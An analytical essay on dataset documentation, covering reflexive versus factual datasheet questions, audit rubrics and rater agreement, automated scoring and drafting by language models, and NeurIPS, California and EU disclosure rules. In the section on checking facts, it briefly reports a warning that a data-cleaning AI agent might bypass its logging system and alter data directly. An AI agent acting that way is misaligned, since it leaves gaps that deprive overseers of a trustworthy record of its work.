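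Designers who favoured reflection generally published their tools without testing whether the questions made anyone more reflexive or improved datasets. In their review, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues name the work on Data Cards and Boyd's study of datasheets as two exceptions among the more widely adopted tools. Tools for scrutiny and repair had the same gap in testing. The review shows that designers have mostly assumed their tools work, but it doesn't show that the tools fail.

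The designers of documentation tools seldom consulted stakeholders, even though the field's templates ask dataset creators whether they consulted the people affected. Thirty proposals never mention involving stakeholders, eleven mention the idea without carrying it out, and eight gathered people's views but didn't build them into the tool. This lack of consultation may explain why practitioners find the questions hard to answer, since few of them had a chance to say so before publication.

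Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues recommend that researchers pause the design of new tools and study why organisations do not adopt the existing ones. They also recommend shifting responsibility for documentation from individual employees to institutions. If the problem is that nobody gets time or credit for answering the questions, another template won't solve it.

### What the answers cost

The visible burden of documentation is the time spent writing it. Most practitioners in the study by Heger and colleagues took 30 minutes to three hours. The most thorough one took five or six hours, but spent only an hour or two of that on the questions themselves. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite six to 24 hours for creating a template for FactSheets, a related form of documentation for AI services.

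Twenty-four hours of writing documentation is a small expense for a well-funded dataset. At $100 an hour, it would cost $2,400, which is less than 4% of the about $67,000 it cost to collect the 62,000 crowdsourced pictures of objects that Andrews and colleagues mention. For a doctoral student who downloads pictures for free, those three working days may be a large part of the project.

Other work is harder to see. Answering a question about how much data workers earned may require another company's payroll records. Practitioners must also do what Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues call ethical interpretive labour. To say which perspectives would be harmful to include, an engineer has to imagine a community, predict how it might react and decide whose objections should count. Her manager may have budgeted only for writing down the answer.

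Reflexive questions take more work to answer than factual ones do. They are partly meant to, so a version that took no effort would defeat their purpose. But the creator does the work while most of the benefit goes to other people, such as users, data workers and data subjects, and under a deadline the easiest answer to nearly every question is "no".

### When a language model writes the answers

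Automation could reduce the effort that documentation takes. In the review by Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 25 tools relied on manual writing, 17 combined human input with automatic drafting, and nine worked almost entirely from machine-readable information. DataDoc Analyzer's developers report that it can process a new document in under a minute. Several practitioners whom Heger and colleagues interviewed would accept more questions if software could fill in the answers, and some expected automatic records to stay accurate for longer than manual ones.

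The case for automating factual fields is good. Many of these practitioners regarded the scripts that build a dataset as the best record of it. A language model can read those scripts and describe each step in plain English, including a filter the engineer has forgotten. Heger and colleagues support automating simple tasks, such as extracting metadata, attaching legal approvals and warning that a section needs an update, but they oppose automation that relieves people of responsibility.

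Some of the work just moves elsewhere. Someone still has to check the draft for invented details and decide whether a use complies with company policy. Software may also make choices that nobody sees. One system in the review automatically leaves out many kinds of "uninteresting" datasets, and a person who later needs one may not know it existed.

Better models will make fewer mistakes, but they cannot supply what nobody wrote down. If an annotator objected to a category in a phone call, a model can include the objection only if someone who was on the call reports it.

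A thoughtful answer to a reflexive question has never proved that the dataset's creator reflected, and it is even weaker evidence now that language models can write one. A model could write "Our ethnic categories reflect the assumptions of the client's home market" about almost any commercial collection of faces. The sentence may well be true, and it might help a user of the dataset, but the creator could publish it without having thought about the categories.

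A model could instead ask the questions and leave people to answer them. A creator without colleagues could have the model interview her, much as participants in the workshop on data statements interviewed one another. If she wrote that the client had supplied the categories, the model could ask whether any picture had fitted none of them, and what the annotator did then. An interview would take longer than generating a draft, and creators might soon learn which answers avoid further questions. It still seems more promising than having the model write the answers, and researchers could test it.

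### How to test reflexive questions directly

A proper test would have to begin before the dataset exists. Researchers could pay teams of two to spend two days building a small collection of labelled faces for an imaginary client. The client's brief would specify five ethnic groups and say the list was open to discussion. Some people in the photographs would not fit any group. Each team could also message two annotators, who would have doubts about the list but mention them only if asked.

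The researchers would randomly give each team one of three templates: an ordinary datasheet, a datasheet with five extra factual questions, or a datasheet with five extra reflexive ones. A factual question might be "Who chose the categories, and from what list?" Its reflexive counterpart might be "Which of your categories seemed too obvious to discuss, and who might disagree?" The extra factual questions would let the researchers check whether any benefit of the reflexive ones comes merely from the added time or the mention of categories. Within each group, half the teams would write their own answers and half could have a language model draft them.

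| Outcome | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Whether a team member raises the poor fit in recorded conversation |
| Writing | Whether the finished document describes it in enough detail for a user to act |
| Changing | Whether the categories differ between the team's first plan and the final dataset |
| Reducing harm | Whether the people in the photographs can find a category they accept, and whether engineers who receive the document avoid an unsuitable use |

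The measures of harm are only proxies, because nobody would deploy the resulting program. The last measure repeats Boyd's experiment with documents that real authors wrote, which would connect what authors do with what readers notice. The people who score the documents should not know which template a team received.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as Boyd's, the researchers would need about 42 teams for each of the three templates, 126 in all, and roughly 500 days of paid work. The gap between factual and reflexive questions is probably smaller, and if it were half as large, they would need about four times as many teams. A research funder could run a cheaper version by randomly choosing which template its grant holders receive at the start of a project, then comparing the plans with the datasets a few years later. The funder would have less control over what each team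 faced, but the datasets would be real.

If the two sets of additional questions worked equally well, the factual ones would be the better choice because people can answer them faster and with less guesswork. If the reflexive group wrote more about the categories without noticing more, the questions would mainly be training people to write the expected paragraph. If teams noticed the problem but kept the client's list, even though they were free to discuss it, better wording would be unlikely to help, and the next trial should vary how much time and money the teams have.

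## Whether the answers can be audited

Critics object that nobody could audit the answers to reflexive questions. An auditor can be anyone outside the team who examines a document, such as a peer reviewer, a customer's lawyer or a researcher comparing datasets. She might check that an answer exists, that it is specific, that its facts are true, or that its author really reflected. Each check needs different evidence. An example is the question "Who chose the categories?" when asked about a collection of faces.

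| What the auditor checks | An answer that fails | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| An answer exists | A blank space | The document |
| The answer is specific | "The project team" | The document, and a rule about how much detail is enough |
| Its facts are true | "The annotators", when the client had emailed them the list | The email, or someone who saw it |
| Its author reflected | "All categories embed power", pasted from an earlier form | Some view of the author's thinking while the team made the dataset |

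An answer's precision doesn't show whether it is accurate or how much thought went into it. An exact date may be wrong, even though an answer as vague as "the project team" may be true. A dataset creator who thought hard about her categories may still publish one vague line because a lawyer cut the rest.

Real documents often fail the easier checks. For *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (2024), Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues examined 25 datasets from the Datasets and Benchmarks track of the NeurIPS conference. Six had no datasheet or similar document. The creators of Programming Puzzles answered the question about future updates with only "GitHub", the name of a code-sharing website. The creators of MOMA-LRG, a set of annotated videos, ticked "yes" when asked whether their paper discussed its limitations and negative social impacts, but Bhardwaj and colleagues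 found neither in it. They preferred the answer of a team that admitted its dataset had no permanent identifier and said it was looking for one.

### A rubric with two standards

Bhardwaj and colleagues also built the fullest published test of whether people can score dataset documentation consistently. Their rubric draws on data curation, the work archivists and librarians do to keep data usable. By the end of the study, the rubric had 19 elements, including the dataset's purpose, how its creators collected it, and whether other people can find it. Each element has a minimum standard, which a document passes or fails, and a standard of excellence, which it meets fully, partly or not at all. Two elements come closest to the concerns of reflexive documentation.

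| Element | Minimum standard | Standard of excellence |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicality | The creators explain how the dataset's benefits outweigh its harms, and discuss informed consent if the data are about people | They go beyond the usual guidelines, for example by describing methods they rejected as potentially harmful |
| Context awareness | They include a positionality statement or similar reflection on the social, political and historical context | They take a reflexive approach, for example by discussing how their field's ideas about knowledge affected their assumptions |

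The minimum standard is easy to meet. Raters pass an element if the documentation discusses it at all, and their instructions tell them not to assess an answer's quality or technical correctness. A creator who admits that her sample is unrepresentative passes, because she has documented the problem. Raters can't mark an element "not applicable", even when context awareness seems to have little to do with a dataset. They must apply the same requirement to BubbleML, which contains simulations of boiling liquids, as to a dataset on complaints against the Chicago police.

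The minimum standard therefore tests whether an answer exists. The standard of excellence also tests whether the answer is specific, since a document is rated "full" only if it covers every aspect listed, but neither standard tests whether the answer is true.

Three graduate students on the research team scored every dataset. They practised on five, then scored ten, five and five more in three rounds, and the team clarified the rubric after each round. The share of scores on which they disagreed fell from 32% in practice to 25%, 23% and finally 7%. Bhardwaj and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better rubric and how much from raters getting used to it. The biggest fall also came in the round where raters could read one another's scores, discuss them and change their own. A reviewer new to the rubric and working alone may be less consistent.

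The overall figure also hides large differences between elements. The next table gives, for each element in each round, the percentage of datasets on which the raters disagreed at either standard.

| Element | Practice (5 datasets) | Round 1 (10) | Round 2 (5) | Round 3 (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and motivation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Environmental footprint | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ethicality | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
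| Context awareness | 60% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Authenticity | 100% | 80% | 40% | 60% |

In a round of five datasets, a single dataset accounts for 20%, so small changes mean little. Still, raters disagreed about context awareness for four of the five datasets in round 2, after they had already scored fifteen datasets. Authenticity, which concerns whether a dataset is what its creators claim, was no easier to score, so the difficulty is not limited to reflexive questions.

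Some disagreements were about the meaning of a word, which a clearer definition can fix. For RefinedWeb, a collection of web text, the raters' scores for "reliability" at the standard of excellence were none, partial and full. One rater gave full marks for a maintenance plan, using the engineering sense of a system that keeps working rather than the archival sense of a record that can stand for the facts it describes.

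A dispute about ethicality is harder to fix, because no definition will settle how much ethical discussion a dataset of objects needs. The dataset was Stanford-ORB, a benchmark for recovering the shape, material and lighting of real objects from images. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that one rater was fully satisfied with its discussion of possible negative impacts, another wanted more, and a third found it insufficient, which gives scores of full, partial and none. A table in the same paper instead lists none, partial and none. In that version, one "none" came from a rater who thought the creators had only repeated a standard ethics statement, and the other from a rater who saw no identifiable risk in the dataset. If the table is right, two raters gave the same score for nearly opposite reasons, and a measure of agreement would treat their scores as matching.

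### What a score of 0.90 means

In *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (2024), Bhardwaj and colleagues extended the work to 60 datasets: the original 25, five more to confirm that the raters were consistent, and 30 in a final round. By then the rubric had 18 elements. In the final round, two of the four raters scored each dataset and then discussed their disagreements. Their median agreement was 0.90.

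That number is an *intraclass correlation coefficient*, a common measure of inter-rater reliability. It compares how much scores vary between items with how much raters differ on the same item. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means raters systematically disagree. On the scale Bhardwaj and colleagues use, 0.75 or above is excellent.

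The coefficient for the average of several raters' scores is (B − W) / B, where B is the variation between elements and W is the variation between raters within an element. Suppose two raters score one dataset on 18 elements, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and disagree on only one element.

| Scores | B | W | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass nine elements, both fail eight, and they split on one | 0.498 | 0.028 | 0.94 |
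| Both pass seventeen elements, and they split on one | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0 |

The raters agreed equally often in both cases. In the second, the elements hardly differ, so a single disagreement is as large as all the variation among them. If both raters had passed all 18 elements, B and W would both be zero and the coefficient would be undefined.

A high coefficient requires elements whose scores differ, and some elements differ without requiring any hard judgement. In the final round, every dataset passed on purpose, suitability and reliability, and every dataset failed on context awareness and environmental footprint. Two raters who agreed on these five would already have some of the contrast that raises the coefficient. The raters were consistent on other elements too, since the median for each of the rubric's categories was between 0.83 and 0.98. But the coefficient of 0.90 is for the average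 of two raters' scores. The usual conversion gives about 0.82 for one rater working alone, which is still excellent on the same scale.

### Thirty failures on context awareness

All 30 datasets failed context awareness because none of the papers had a dedicated positionality statement. A list of the authors' institutions did not count. This is a clear finding about what the papers contain, but it is very little evidence of whether people can judge the quality of a reflexive answer. Raters can agree that a statement is missing without being able to tell a thoughtful one from an empty one, and these raters had no statements to read. They also never applied the standard of excellence, because a document has to pass the minimum first.

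The criterion had also become easier to apply. Under the earlier rubric, documentation could include a positionality statement "or similar reflection", so raters had to decide what was similar enough. In the later version, which Bhardwaj and colleagues summarise in a poster, the minimum standard is that the documentation includes a positionality statement. Raters will agree more often under the new wording, mainly because it removes most of the judgement.

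The narrower wording can favor less informative documents. The clinic team's uninformative introduction, "We are two women and a man", would presumably pass. A paper that explained who chose its labels, what they overlooked and which annotators objected might fail if it never presented this as a positionality statement. A creator who had good reasons not to describe herself in public might also fail.

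Another presence check of the same conference track gave a very different impression. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) covers 232 papers that introduced datasets there from 2021 to 2023, the same years as the later rubric study. About 58% mentioned social concerns, compared with 12% in a sample from journals devoted to describing data. Both checks can be correct, because a dataset creator can mention a social concern without discussing her own position. But reporting only one could make the field look fairly conscientious or wholly unreflective.

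Bhardwaj and colleagues found no improvement over time in the amount of documentation. The median dataset in their final sample passed 78% of the minimum standards in 2021, 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023, even though the conference had added requirements. With about ten datasets a year, the decline may be due to chance, but it gives little reason to think the added requirements produced fuller answers.

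### Indicators, criteria and fields

Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) try to leave less to the rater's judgement in *TEDI*, which breaks the ethics and trustworthiness of a dataset into 143 indicators. Each becomes a question about the documentation, such as "Does the document mention that data subjects provided consent?" The possible answers are not applicable, no, yes, and yes with evidence or justification.

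The last option, "yes with evidence", is useful because it makes an answer more specific without requiring the rater to grade it. If a dataset's creators report that consent was voluntary, the answer is "yes". If they also reproduce the message they sent to participants, the answer becomes "yes with evidence", and an auditor can read the message and decide whether people were free to refuse.

Hutiri and colleagues deliberately leave that decision outside their method. They stress that a "yes" confirms only that the document contains the information, and that a "no" is not evidence about the dataset either way. The consent form for World Wide Dishes, the food dataset, would have earned "yes with evidence" even before anyone discovered that some contributors couldn't understand it. The method is better for comparing many datasets than for approving one. Hutiri and colleagues used it on 114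 datasets containing human voices and found that few documented consent, privacy or harmful content. Creators who recruited people directly or through crowdsourcing were more likely to mention ethical matters than those who scraped the web.

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) introduces DataRubrics, a system that scores ten aspects of data quality against quantifiable criteria. Its developers object that existing checklists and datasheets lack standard, quantifiable criteria, so weak datasets may get through review. They manually scored 100 papers submitted to the NeurIPS track, then used language models to score papers from conferences on language, vision, speech and machine learning.

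DataRubrics is meant to measure how good a dataset is, while TEDI only records what the creators disclosed. The DataRubrics developers highlight data source, annotation methods, quality assurance, originality, reproducibility and documentation. The phone photographs with seven ethnicities could do well on all six if the pictures were new, the instructions were clear and a second annotator checked each label. Those results would still not show that the list had no category for a Syrian face or that the annotators had no say in it.

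Using a language model to score documentation makes large surveys cheap, and a model is probably good at detecting whether a paper mentions pay. It may also apply a criterion more evenly than a tired reviewer. But even perfectly consistent scores can be wrong about what matters. If one model writes a reflexive answer and another scores it, the document can get a high score without anyone having thought about the dataset.

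Machine-readable formats automate the simplest check, whether a field is empty. For Croissant, the format with twenty responsible-AI fields, NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* reads a dataset's file, shows its creator which of these fields are present, and lets her fill in the rest. It can't check whether she has followed the guidance beside the fields, which is much more demanding. Under this guidance, she should describe the actual distribution instead of writing that a dataset "may contain demographic bias". She might write, for example, that most annotators came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada and had higher education. If the data come from one institution, she should explain how its practices and norms may have affected the data.

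Another field covers who carried out each step, from collection to quality review, and how crowdworkers were recruited and paid. It does not cover who had the authority to change a step, so an annotator's employer could complete it accurately without mentioning that the client had rejected every suggestion.

Even the existence of a file can be weak evidence of human effort. *Croissant Baker* (2026) reports that 426 of the 497 papers accepted to the track in 2025, or 85.7%, had a Croissant file that software could retrieve. Only three of the 72 papers with no public address for a dataset had such a file, compared with 423 of the other 425. The high rate among those 425 is probably due largely to the websites that host the data. NeurIPS lists several that generate the file automatically, but creators still have to write the reflexive fields themselves.

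### Checking facts, and checking thought

An auditor needs evidence from outside the document to check whether an answer is true, and good records can provide it. *Scrub Data* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents help people clean data and keep a history of each decision. Two curators used it for three days to prepare the benchmark Movebench, and they plan to publish the full history so that others can reproduce every step from the raw data to the finished dataset. An auditor could then test a claim such as "we removed only duplicates" by repeating the step. The developers warn that an agent might still bypass the system and change the data directly, which would leave a gap in the history.

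A record can be authentic and still contain false information. The toolkit for Bhardwaj and colleagues' rubric gives the example of a government issuing an authentic passport to a person who doesn't exist. Similarly, an auditor who confirms that nobody has altered a log of annotators' objections still doesn't know whether a manager left some out. She would have to ask the annotators, preferably without their manager present.

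Most of the evidence on questions about power is in company emails, contracts and payroll records, which clients often treat as secret. An independent auditor could read them under a confidentiality agreement and publish only whether they support the answer. That would take much more work than scoring a document. Bhardwaj and colleagues needed between 35 minutes and two hours per dataset to read and score what its creators had written, and about an hour on average in later rounds. The NeurIPS track received 987 submissions in 2023. If two raters each spent an hour on every submission, reading and scoring alone would take nearly 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person. Auditors could instead check the facts in a random sample, since creators who might have to produce their emails have a reason to describe them accurately.

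This kind of check cannot establish whether the author reflected. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that auditing documents can turn into "box ticking instead of genuine reflection", and that reading about a process is no substitute for being involved in it. Boyd came closer to observing reflection by recording engineers as they thought aloud, but only for a 25-minute task. Few companies would let a stranger record months of meetings, and people who knew they were being recorded would probably speak more carefully.

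An auditor can look for traces of reflection. If a team's plan had five racial groups and the finished dataset has a sixth for children whose parents come from two different groups, somebody probably noticed a problem. But the change might have come from a client's lawyer, and a team that thought carefully could have kept its original list. The traces are worth recording as facts about the dataset, but they are not grounds for certifying its creators as reflexive.

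### Rewriting a question about power

Much of the difficulty comes from how designers word the questions. Suppose a template includes the question "How did power relations affect your dataset?" One creator writes a page about colonial history, another writes "the client was in charge", and a third writes "not applicable". Raters would have no shared basis for comparing these answers, and the creators might reasonably say they didn't know what the designers wanted.

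To *operationalise* a concept is to turn it into a question, criterion or measurement that different people can apply in the same way. The vague question could become three questions that an auditor can check.

| Sub-question | Evidence | A true answer that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the final list of labels? | The dated message or minutes approving it | The name of a manager who approved whatever the client sent |
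| Could annotators object without going through the person who gives them work? | Their instructions, and private interviews with a few of them | "Yes, by email", when nobody dared to write |
| How many objections did they make, and how many changed the guidelines? | A log of objections, and dated versions of the guidelines | "None", which fits both contented and frightened annotators |

For the phone photographs, the company in Sofia would presumably have answered that the client set the labels, annotators took any questions to their manager, and there were no objections or changes. These answers would be short and specific, and two auditors with the records would probably score them the same way. A user would also learn from them that annotators could report problems to the client only through their own manager, which a standard datasheet doesn't show.

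The number of objections would be easy to misread, though. Like the campus assault figures, it partly measures how safe people feel reporting. A company with nine objections and four changes may have better guidelines than one with none, because its workers expected somebody to listen. If clients rewarded companies for a high rate of changes, managers could log every spelling correction as an objection. The count is more useful when it comes with the number of annotators, the length of the project and a description of how annotators could object.

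Rewriting the question also loses much of its original purpose. An annotator who has come to see a category as self-evident won't object to it. None of the three sub-questions covers the people in the photographs, who had no chance to object, or the client's reasons for choosing these seven groups. A designer could add a sub-question for each gap, but the longer form would still miss whatever the designer had taken for granted.

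It seems better to keep the checkable questions and add an open one, such as "Describe an objection that you rejected, and your reasons." An auditor can confirm that someone made the objection and that the guidelines stayed the same, without having to grade the reasons. For a team as small as the one in Sofia, the company could combine objections from several projects so that its client couldn't guess who had made them.

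### Answers to argue with

Demanding a score may be a mistake. In their study of 25 datasets, Bhardwaj and colleagues consider whether raters need to agree, and suggest a version of their framework that would produce questions and recommendations instead of ratings. They think disagreement between raters could prompt deeper reflection. Under that version, the raters of Stanford-ORB would have sent its creators their different views on how much ethical discussion the dataset needed, and the creators could have replied.

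Google's *The Data Cards Playbook* includes an exercise with a similar purpose. Two reviewers evaluate a finished Data Card, and their assessments are meant to help its producers improve it.

This suits reflexive answers well. Their purpose is to show a choice to people who might have made it differently, and one of those people may have a good objection that no rubric anticipated. A grade is less useful to a dataset's creator. A creator who gets "full" has little reason to think further, and one who gets "none" may copy a paragraph from someone who got "full".

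Some decisions need a common standard. A conference has to accept or reject a paper, and authors can fairly complain if the result depends on which reviewer they get. Peer review already has this problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a 2014 NeurIPS experiment suggesting that a different committee would have chosen only half of the accepted papers. Adding an unscored question about power to that decision would give reviewers more to disagree about and further encourage authors to write what they think reviewers want.

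A conference could reject papers that leave the factual answers blank, while keeping the open answers out of the decision. Reviewers, data workers and data subjects could comment publicly on the open answers, and the dataset's creators could respond. Data workers would need a way to comment anonymously. Most documents would probably attract no comments, but for a disputed dataset, a user might learn that an annotator considered the seven ethnicities unusable and that the client kept them because its product needed them. She could then decide whether the client's reason applies to her own project, which she could not do with a score of "partial".

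## Whether conferences and laws should require the answers

Conferences and laws now require answers to some factual questions about datasets. NeurIPS can reject a dataset paper that does not answer them, California has required AI companies to publish summaries of their training data since January 2026, and the European Union has rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. None of these rules requires anyone to say who chose the labels or who could object to them.

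### The NeurIPS rules

When authors had more freedom over how to document their datasets, the documentation varied a great deal. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) examined 238 papers from the conference's datasets track. The share with a datasheet rose from 48% in 2021 to 62% in 2022, then fell to 53% in 2023. Only 40% of the papers discussed ethics, possible harms or wider effects. Of the 41 papers that used crowdworkers, 13 did not name the platform, so readers could not look into the working conditions there.

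The track made a Croissant file compulsory in 2025, and most authors supplied the core fields. NeurIPS reports that 11.9% of files lacked licence information at first and under 1% lacked the dataset's name. Very few authors filled in the responsible-AI fields, which take more thought. In a survey of 851 authors, 63% thought the hosting and metadata rules improved quality standards, but those rules did not yet require the responsible-AI fields.

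The track's chairs made eight of the responsible-AI fields compulsory in 2026 (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). Under the NeurIPS hosting guidelines, authors must describe the dataset's limitations, biases, sensitive information, validated uses and social impact. They must also state whether it contains synthetic data, which datasets it came from, and how people or programs collected, cleaned and labelled it. Leaving these fields out "may constitute grounds for rejection".

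Reviewers receive an automated report listing which fields are present, then judge whether the answers are adequate. The track bans the use of language models in reviewing. NeurIPS tells reviewers to let authors fix small gaps and to report placeholder text, which can get a paper rejected without review. If reviewers are unsure whether a dataset respects consent, they can send the paper to ethics reviewers, who advise but can't reject it.

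Two NeurIPS rules conflict. NeurIPS asks authors to describe the team's institutional affiliations, language background and location in the field about who did the work. But reviewers normally don't know who the authors are, and NeurIPS (2026) warns authors not to reveal their identity in the Croissant file. A team that follows both rules can say little about itself before acceptance. The final version of a paper must include funding and competing interests, so authors could also describe their own part in the dataset then.

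NeurIPS asks about labour and also sets a rule. Its handbook requires authors who use crowdworkers to pay at least the minimum hourly rate where the work is done. This is stronger than requiring disclosure, but the Buenos Aires labelling company would have met this rule because it paid the legal minimum, which came to less than two dollars an hour.

### California's summaries

California's training-data transparency act, AB 2013, applies to generative AI systems released or substantially changed since 2022 that Californians can use, including free ones. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code lists twelve topics that developers must cover on their websites. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serve the system's purpose, the number and types of data points, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. Developers must also say whether the data include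 copyrighted material or personal information, how they cleaned the data, and when they collected and first used them.

For labelled data, developers must state the types of labels. They don't have to say who chose them, who applied them or what those people earned. They must disclose that the data include personal information, but not whether anyone agreed to its use.

An earlier version of the bill required a "description of each dataset". According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators replaced this with a "high-level summary" partly because a company's choice of datasets might be a trade secret. The act does not define the phrase, and Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that a description such as "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" might or might not be enough.

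*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published description groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users, human trainers and synthetic data. Human trainers are data workers, and the act lets a company name them without describing them further.

The duty is in force but may not last. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, arguing that it compels speech and exposes trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it, though he found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November.

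### The European Union's two rules

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies that provide them must have data-governance practices covering their design choices, the origin of the data, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, and steps such as labelling and cleaning. They must look for biases that could endanger people's health, safety or rights, and take account of the setting in which people will use the system.

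The article also covers the assumptions a company makes about what its data measure and represent. Of these rules, this one comes closest to reflexivity. A regulator could reasonably use it to ask why a company assumed that five ethnic groups would cover everyone its system might be used on. But a company can state an assumption without examining where it came from, and a busy official might accept "we assume five groups" as sufficient.

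Companies put this information in a technical file, and the Act explicitly mentions datasheets as part of it. Regulators can demand the file, but the public can't. Article 10 was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Even on the original timetable, four months would be too short to judge Article 10's effects.

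The other rule concerns general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Their providers must publish a summary of the training content, using a template the Commission issued in July 2025. The template is more specific than California's act. Providers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content they scraped (smaller companies can list fewer). They also describe their use of licensed, user and synthetic data, and explain how they respected copyright opt-outs. This duty began in August 2025 for new models, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine providers from August 2026.

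The owner of a large website can learn from such a list whether a company scraped the site. A patient who posted there learns much less, because the template has no field about the people in the data.

### What the rules leave out

| Subject | NeurIPS, 2026 | California | EU, Article 10 | EU, public template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Parent datasets, collection methods, dates and places | Sources or owners | Origin and collection | Large public datasets, most-scraped domains |
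| Purpose | What the data measure, and for which uses this is established | How the data serve the system | What the data should measure, and why personal data was first collected | Purposes of the crawlers |
| Labour | Who did each step, and crowdworkers' platform and pay | Nothing | Labelling methods | Nothing on pay or conditions |
| Consent | Legal and ethical basis for sensitive data | Only whether personal information is present | Left to data-protection law | Copyright opt-outs |
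| Affected groups | Groups over- or under-represented, possible harms | Nothing | Biases that threaten safety or rights | Languages in the data |
| Power | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Some questions about power have checkable answers. "Who approved the final list of labels?" is as factual as anything in California's act, and a company could usually answer it in a line. The bottom row is empty because lawmakers and conference organisers have left out these questions along with those that call for introspection.

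Many commercial datasets also fall outside these rules. The Western European company that ordered faces of "five different ethnicities" wasn't submitting a paper or building a chatbot. Article 10 might cover its product if the system identified people at a distance, but not if it only checked that a traveller matched a passport. Even if Article 10 applied, it would not give the contractor in Sofia or its workers any right to see the technical file or comment on it.

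### Requiring reflection

The best argument for making reflexive answers compulsory is that people tend to leave voluntary fields empty. This happened at NeurIPS in 2025, and Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite similar findings from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Most datasets there have little documentation, and the fields about social and ethical matters contain the least.

Some practitioners whom Miceli and colleagues interviewed wanted the law to require documentation. They thought this would be an excellent incentive for companies that now treat it as optional. The engineer in Barcelona said if documenting were part of the deadline, companies wouldn't leave it for another time. A rule would give someone like him a reason to spend time on documentation, and his manager would have to accept it.

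A rule can only require documentation, not reflection. Miceli and colleagues, who made the case for reflexive documentation, warn that documentation is "neither constitutive to, nor sufficient for, reflection". A team can examine its assumptions without writing anything down, and a page about those assumptions doesn't show that the team examined them. If regulators push only for documents, companies may treat the work as an administrative exercise. The 2020 NeurIPS impact statements partly support this concern, since authors wrote a great deal but often in general terms.

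Miceli and colleagues would rather have policy encourage a reflexive mindset and create the conditions for it. They suggest that European data-protection law may already do some of this, because it requires companies to assess the risks of what they do with personal data, which should lead to at least some thought about the people concerned. The aim is sensible but vague, and it is hard to see how a regulator would tell whether a company had the right mindset.

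In the United States, a law that compelled reflexive answers would probably also conflict with the Constitution. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judge in xAI's case let California's act stand largely because he thought it compelled only commercial speech, namely information that helps people choose between products. In 2024 the appeals court now hearing xAI's case blocked part of another California law, which required social networks to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court held that such reports would probably force a company to express views on contested subjects. A compulsory essay on how power shaped a dataset looks much more like those reports than like a list of sources.

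The Constitution doesn't bind a private conference in this way, so NeurIPS could require the essay. It would then have to decide how to handle bad essays, and raters have not yet shown that they can grade them consistently.

### Requiring only facts

The alternative is to require checkable facts and leave reflection voluntary. Courts are more likely to accept this, and auditors can use the answers. NeurIPS and the two governments do roughly this now, though some NeurIPS fields, such as social impact, involve a lot of judgement.

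The checkable questions about who approved the labels and what happened to annotators' objections would fill much of the bottom row of the table. They would still miss assumptions that everybody shared, so an open question would be worth adding. It should be optional, because a few answers from authors with something to say may be more useful than thousands written only to meet a requirement.

Factual demands have a limit too. At the November hearing, one judge asked where California's power to demand information ends. California had argued in its brief that the summaries are factual descriptions of a product. Pay and authority over labels are facts about how a company made the product, so a court might decide that requiring them goes further than requiring a product description. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling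 for xAI could undo much broader transparency requirements.

### Whose duty it should be

A doctoral student who submits a dataset to NeurIPS must fill in the same fields as a large company's research team, and she often has no help. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues want to move the responsibility from individuals to institutions. In practice, a university or employer would have to pay for the time, keep the records, and appoint someone who can find out what a contractor earned. The institution, rather than the last person to handle the data, would also have to answer for a blank form.

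This would help practitioners who inherit a dataset from another team and don't know its history. An individual cannot supply a payroll record that her employer never requested, however much she is pressured.

Commercial data poses a further problem because several institutions are involved. Miceli and colleagues advise regulators to consider the relationships between companies as well as individual companies, because a powerful company can avoid a duty by outsourcing the work. Neither the client nor the contractor can be relied on to report the other's view, so it seems best to make the client responsible for the record and require a section that the contractor and its workers write and the client can't edit.

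Legal departments make it harder for institutions than for most individuals to admit failings in their datasets. A student may admit that she never checked whether the people in her photographs had agreed, but a company's lawyer will probably delete such an admission.

### Why the answers are bland

The lawyer has a point, because a developer that describes its copyrighted sources in detail under California's act also gives potential plaintiffs a list of them. An honest answer about consent or pay could also be used as evidence.

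Vague answers are risky once a case reaches court. In September 2026 a judge in a copyright suit heard that Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, over a span of 17 years, as training material. He called the likelihood that it had used only nine "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. But Meta's opponents in the suit had every reason to check its disclosure. Public summaries rarely get such attention, so bland answers are still safer for most companies.

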